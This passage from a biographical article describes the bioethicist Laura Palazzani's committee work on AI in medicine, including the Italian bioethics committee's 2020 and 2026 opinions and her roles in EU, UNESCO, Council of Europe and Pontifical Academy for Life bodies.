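- Test AI systems before use and monitor them afterwards, train them on good data, and add a computer scientist or AI expert to the ethics committees that review trials.
- Tell patients about the risks, benefits and limits of AI, keep "meaningful human control", and offer another route to patients who do not want the technology.
- Let interdisciplinary commissions revise the training of health workers as the technology changes.
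- Teach ethics to engineers and developers, and include it in their codes of conduct.
- Help citizens to take part in the debate, for example through events in schools.
- Update the rules on liability.
- Fund research on AI in the public health service as well as in private companies.

The members wrote that AI had advanced a great deal in perception and much less in reasoning and argument, which is no longer true.

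### The 2026 opinion on AI and care

The committee returned to the subject on 27 February 2026, in *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Palazzani was no longer a member, though twelve people from her last committee were. Four others drafted it, including the psychiatrist Tonino Cantelmi and the private law professor Alberto Gambino. Twenty-four of the members present voted for it and one abstained.

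The drafters kept the main rule of 2020, that AI assists and a human decides, and quoted the earlier opinion on the duty to inform patients. Their conclusion also repeats, almost word for word, a passage about the need for lawyers and doctors to "talk to each other" from the text Palazzani edited.

In 2020 the committee's members had assumed that a doctor would stand between the patient and the machine, but patients now consult generative AI on their own. The 2026 drafters feared that, without a doctor, people might misunderstand the answers or misdiagnose themselves. They were especially concerned about mental health, where they thought software might help people who have little access to care but should not replace a therapist.

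They were also more precise about consent. When AI helps make a diagnosis, the patient should give specific consent. When it only supports or monitors treatment, consent concerns the treatment as a whole. In both cases the doctor should explain that AI is in use, what it does, and that its results are probabilities and can be wrong. Italian law now gives patients a right to know about the use of AI. But the drafters did not repeat the 2020 recommendation to offer an alternative to patients who object, so it is unclear what happens to someone who refuses specific consent.

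Palazzani wants a legal right to an explanation, but the drafters asked for less. They thought a doctor needs to know how reliable a system is and when it is likely to fail, but does not need to follow every step inside it. They said manufacturers should publish what they trained the system on and what it is for. This approach is more realistic than Palazzani's, but it depends on good evidence about performance, and the drafters dropped the earlier demand for controlled comparisons with doctors. They relied more on the rules for medical devices, while warning that official approval does not guarantee proper use.

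They wanted the law to divide liability among doctors, hospitals, developers and manufacturers. They argued that doctors who always carry the blame may order needless tests to protect themselves. They also mentioned proposals to make machines liable, backed by compulsory insurance or a fund that manufacturers pay into. They did not reject this idea, although Palazzani rejected "electronic persons".

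For later uses of health data, they discussed an October 2025 World Medical Association statement on "consent by governance". Under this model, patients give their own consent and also rely on institutions to supervise complex systems that they cannot realistically understand.

Mori voted for the opinion this time but added a long note. He objected most to a sentence that makes it a priority to protect the doctor's professional autonomy, along with the patient and the relationship between them. He argued that a 2017 law bases that relationship on the patient's informed consent. He feared that the committee's idea of "relational autonomy", in which a person's autonomy grows or shrinks with their circumstances and relationships, could justify putting the patient's wishes second. The opinion does not go that far, and relational autonomy is more established in bioethics than he allowed, but the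 sentence about doctors gives some grounds for his concern.

He also complained that statements such as "the doctor remains responsible" are only exhortations. The same is true of the 2020 text, in which the members called for meaningful human control without explaining how a hospital could tell whether a doctor had exercised it.

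## What did she do in European, UNESCO and Vatican bodies?

Palazzani held several other appointments while she was on the Italian committee. In 2018, for example, she was also advising the European Commission and UNESCO, representing Italy on a Council of Europe committee, and serving in the Vatican. The dates come from her LUMSA CV. Like the Italian committee's opinions, the texts these bodies adopted are weak evidence of her own views.

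### The European Group on Ethics

The European Group on Ethics (EGE) has advised the European Commission since 1991 on ethical questions that science and technology raise for EU laws and policies, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its members are independent experts. Palazzani served three terms, which her CV dates 2010 to 2015, 2016 to 2021 and 2022 to 2023. The second may have started a little later, because the news site Eunews reported in March 2017 that the Commission had chosen fifteen experts for the group, with Palazzani as the Italian among them.

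A year later the group finished a statement on AI, *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). In its summary, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies called existing efforts to deal with the moral and legal problems of AI "a patchwork of disparate initiatives". It wanted a common ethical and legal framework that countries would recognize internationally, and proposed nine principles as a start:

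- Human dignity, which limits how far algorithms may classify people without their knowledge. People should also know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human being.
- Autonomy, which here belongs to people. They must be able to control the systems and know enough about them to do so.
- Responsibility for developing AI that serves social and environmental ends, which citizens should choose democratically.
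- Justice, equity and solidarity, including fair access to the benefits and early detection of bias in data.
- Democracy, so that public debate decides how to regulate the technology.
- The rule of law and accountability, so that people who suffer harm can get redress.
- Security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity, which covers protection against hackers as well as accidents.
- Data protection and privacy.
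- Sustainability, for the environment and for future generations.

The principles can conflict, and the statement does not rank them. For example, a hospital that shares its patients' records to train a program for diagnosing a rare disease acts in solidarity with other patients, but its own patients lose some privacy. The hospital has to decide how much privacy to give up.

Parts of the statement resemble what Palazzani later wrote under her own name. The quotation marks around "autonomous" in the title reflect the group's view that only human beings are autonomous in the moral sense, and she makes the same objection in her 2021 article on AI and health. The group also took up "meaningful human control", which became her main demand for medicine. But she was one member of the group. The rapporteur, who leads the drafting, was the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, according to the Delft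 Design for Values Institute's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She may have argued for these points in the group or learned them there.

The Commission used the EGE's statement almost immediately. In March 2018, it invited experts to join a new group on AI and asked for draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year that would build on the statement, according to an announcement on Wired-Gov, which republishes government news.

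### The European Parliament's hearing on AI and medicine

On 2 December 2020, Palazzani appeared at an online hearing on AI and medicine held by the European Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age. She was on the first panel, which dealt with governance. The National Bioethics Committee lists the hearing among its members' international activities.

The Italian committee's opinion on AI in medicine, from six months earlier, and her 2021 article are the best evidence of her position at the time, though neither records her testimony.

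She had more experience with the Italian parliament, which heard her on end-of-life questions in 2004, 2006 and 2016, and again in 2024, after she had left the national committee. It also consulted her on gender in 2009 and on assisted reproduction in 2019.

### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Palazzani was a member of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee (IBC) from 2016 to 2023. The committee has 36 independent experts from different countries, appointed by UNESCO's director-general. It studies new developments in the life sciences and advises UNESCO, and it helped prepare the 2005 UNESCO declaration on bioethics and human rights.

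The committee completed a report on big data and health in September 2017. It covers consent, privacy, data ownership and fair access to the benefits. These are harder to protect when researchers combine large collections of records and reuse them for unforeseen purposes. For example, a patient who gives blood for a diabetes study cannot give informed consent to a study that another researcher will think of ten years later. Palazzani's own answer, in her 2021 article, is a single consent that covers later studies.

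Palazzani was Italy's official delegate to the Council of Europe's committee on biomedicine from 2013 to 2025. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. The committee prepares texts that the member governments can adopt as recommendations or treaties. It was called DH-BIO for most of her term, and her Global Solutions Initiative profile still uses that name. A delegate speaks for a government, so positions she took there would be even weaker evidence of her own opinions than an EGE or UNESCO text.

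In November 2019 the committee adopted an action plan on human rights and technologies in biomedicine for 2020 to 2025. As part of the plan, it commissioned a report from Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at Oxford, on how AI affects the relationship between doctor and patient. Palazzani was therefore working on this problem for both the Council of Europe and the Italian committee at about the same time.

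She also spoke at the Global Summit, a World Health Organization-supported meeting of national ethics committees, in Mexico City in 2014 and in Lisbon in 2022. For the 2016 summit in Berlin, she sat on the organizing committee and was rapporteur for a background paper on biolaw.

### The Pontifical Academy for Life

Pope John Paul II founded the academy in 1994 to defend and promote the value of human life and the dignity of the person. It studies questions in medicine and law, trains people in bioethics, and informs Church leaders and the public about its results. It does not make Church doctrine. In October 2022, the academy said that its documents go to the Vatican's doctrinal office before publication, according to Catholic News Agency.

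According to her CV, Palazzani became a corresponding member in 2008. At that time, members had to sign a declaration that "every human being is a person" and that the embryo is the same human being who later grows up and dies. She had already defended both claims in her first book.

Pope Francis approved the new *Statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life* on 18 October 2016, and they took effect the following January. The pope names up to seventy ordinary members for five-year terms, renewable until they turn eighty. The academy's governing council chooses the corresponding members, also for five years, and can reappoint them twice. Both ranks attend the annual assembly, present papers, vote, and suggest new members and subjects of study.

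The statutes dropped the signed declaration. New members still had to commit to defending the value of life and human dignity, interpreted in line with Church teaching, but they could belong to any religion. The academy could expel a member for a public and deliberate statement clearly against these principles.

### Her reappointment in 2017

The terms of all earlier members ended on 31 December 2016. Magister (2017), an Italian journalist who has criticized the changes, counted 132 such members. The academy therefore had no members for the first months of 2017, although its new rules were already in place.

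Palazzani was not among the 45 ordinary and five honorary members Pope Francis named on 13 June 2017, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 13.06.2017* (2017). The ordinary members included Francesco D'Agostino, a philosopher of law at Tor Vergata who had written an introduction to bioethics with her.

Her appointment came in August, when the academy published the names of 89 corresponding members. She is on the copy of the list published by FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic doctors' associations. The National Catholic Register reported in *Respected US Pro-Lifers Prominent Among Latest Pontifical Academy for Life Appointments* that 28 of the 89 were new to the academy. If the date in her CV is right, Palazzani was one of the 61 returning members, and the 2017 appointment continued a nine-year membership after a gap of a few months.

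### Ordinary member and the governing council

She became an ordinary member in 2021, according to her English CV. The Italian version has "2001", clearly a typing error, since it also lists her as a corresponding member until 2021.

The appointment itself is harder to find. Francis named four ordinary members in February 2021, but Palazzani was not among them, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 12.02.2021* (2021). He named fourteen more on 15 October 2022, again without Palazzani. Seven of them had been corresponding members, according to an academy statement reproduced in Exaudi's *Converging on the person. Emerging technologies for the common good* (2022). Since the Vatican does announce such promotions, her absence from both lists is odd.

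The Holy See Press Office's bulletin *Resignations and Appointments, 15.10.2022* (2022) does list her elsewhere, as one of five new members of the governing council. This is good indirect evidence of her rank, because under the 2016 statutes four of the six counselors appointed by the pope must be ordinary members. Of the other two, one is proposed by the Dicastery for the Laity, the Family and Life (a Vatican department), and the other is the head of the John Paul II Institute, which studies marriage and the family.

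Philippe Bordeyne took the institute's seat as its head. The dicastery's seat must have been the one still empty in October, because the pope gave it to the dicastery's secretary three months later (the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 11.01.2023* (2023)). The other four seats were for ordinary members. Noël Simard, Jacques Simporé and Margarita Bofarull, who were all ordinary members by February 2021, held three of them, and Palazzani held the fourth. Unless the pope departed from his own statutes, she was therefore an ordinary member by October 2022, which matches her CV.

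The council meets at least twice a year. It decides the academy's general direction, approves the programs of its assemblies and chooses the corresponding members. Palazzani was a corresponding member before she joined the council.

### The dispute over the academy's direction

When she joined the council, there was already a dispute over the academy's purpose. It had begun with the new statutes and the appointments of 2017, under Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who had become president in 2016. Critics objected that some new members questioned the Church's teaching on contraception. They also objected to Nigel Biggar, an Anglican theologian at Oxford who had supported legal abortion up to 18 weeks. Paglia answered that the academy "trusts its members" and that none of them was trying to weaken the Church's teaching.

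In the summer of 2022, the academy used Twitter to promote a book based on a seminar at which one participant had discussed whether contraception might sometimes be legitimate, according to Catholic News Agency's *What is the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life*. The argument intensified that October, when Francis appointed new ordinary members. They included Mariana Mazzucato, a University College London economist who had shared posts in favor of abortion rights on Twitter, and the bioethicist Roberto Dell'Oro, who had said three days before his appointment that abortion should stay legal until a fetus can feel pain.

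The National Catholic Register's *Why Are So Many New Pontifical Academy for Life Members at Odds* gives both sides at length. George Woodall, a moral theologian who once worked for the academy, accepted that it could use experts who did not share the faith, as long as they did not deny or attack central moral teachings. Other critics pointed to the statutes, which say the pope chooses ordinary members partly for their "faithful service" in defending everyone's right to life.

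The academy replied that it is a body for study and research, where people from different backgrounds should debate. It added that bishops and papal ambassadors had been consulted about every candidate. Paglia said the academy was "definitely against abortion" and wanted Mazzucato for her work on inequality, which he said also causes deaths. He thought four tweets could not reveal her deepest convictions.

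The critics have the stronger argument about the statutes. The academy admits non-Catholics because it values debate, but the clause about defending the right to life applies to them as well. Paglia's reply works only if someone who supports legal abortion can still defend the right to life by opposing inequality, which the critics denied.

A second complaint concerned the council itself. Cascioli (2022), in *Defenders of life and abortionists*, called the changes a "purge". He wrote that two departing members, Adriano Pessina and Mónica López Barahona, had repeatedly protested that Paglia took positions the council did not share or even know about. Both kept their ordinary membership of the academy. But the 2017 council's five-year term had ended, and the pope replaced all four of its ordinary members. He may have been removing two critics, or it may have been a normal change of personnel.

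The evidence does not place Palazzani on the side of either Paglia or his critics. She took one of the four seats, but that does not show that she agreed with Paglia, and Cascioli does not mention her. Her strict views on embryos are close to those of Paglia's critics, but she had spent twenty years on a committee of Catholic and secular members and believes in the kind of discussion that the academy was defending. She also belonged to the Dicastery for the Laity, the Family and Life, which Cascioli praises for keeping to the traditional approach.

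The academy's texts from her time on the council are not evidence of her views either, because the statutes do not require the council to approve each text. One example is the short lexicon on the end of life that the academy published in August 2024. According to the Catholic Herald (2025), it loosened the rules on giving food and water to patients in a vegetative state while still opposing euthanasia. The subject is close to Palazzani's work, since by her definition such a patient is still a person.

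### The academy under Leo XIV

Paglia left in April 2025, and Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's chancellor since 2011, became president in May, according to GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy for Life*. Pegoraro had been the academy's second-ranking official throughout the dispute, and he defended its continuity in Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, describing it as a place of study and dialogue among experts "since its beginning".

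Pope Leo XIV approved new statutes on 27 February 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026) keeps the ranks of members, the council and the five-year terms. It adds a category of "supporters", whom the council appoints for three years. Leo did not bring back the signed declaration, but he kept the clause about Church teaching that critics had accused the academy of ignoring.

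The 2016 reform ended everyone's term, but the new statutes did not, so Palazzani's five years on the council should run until October 2027. Her ordinary membership is less certain. If it began in 2021, her first term ends during 2026, and the pope must renew it for her to remain a member. Her CV, updated in 2026, lists both positions as current.

### Other Vatican work and the G20 group with IBM

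Palazzani was a member of the Dicastery for the Laity, the Family and Life from 2018 to 2023. Since 2016 she has also sat on the scientific council of the Courtyard of the Gentiles, a Vatican forum where believers and nonbelievers discuss culture and ethics.

Palazzani has also worked on AI policy for the academy. The academy and IBM were among the first signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles from February 2020, and later formed a joint group to write for the G20. Her CV lists six people in the group, including her, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Pegoraro, and Carlo Casalone, a Jesuit who belongs to the academy.

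The group worked on a "human centric approach" to digital transformation, and its title included the phrase "from pillars to actionable policies". Her CV does not date this work, but the group was probably active around 2021, because her profile at the Global Solutions Initiative, which brings policy proposals to the G20, gives her EGE years as 2010 to 2021. The profile lists her under the academy instead of LUMSA and calls her a corresponding member, which would fit a promotion late in 2021.
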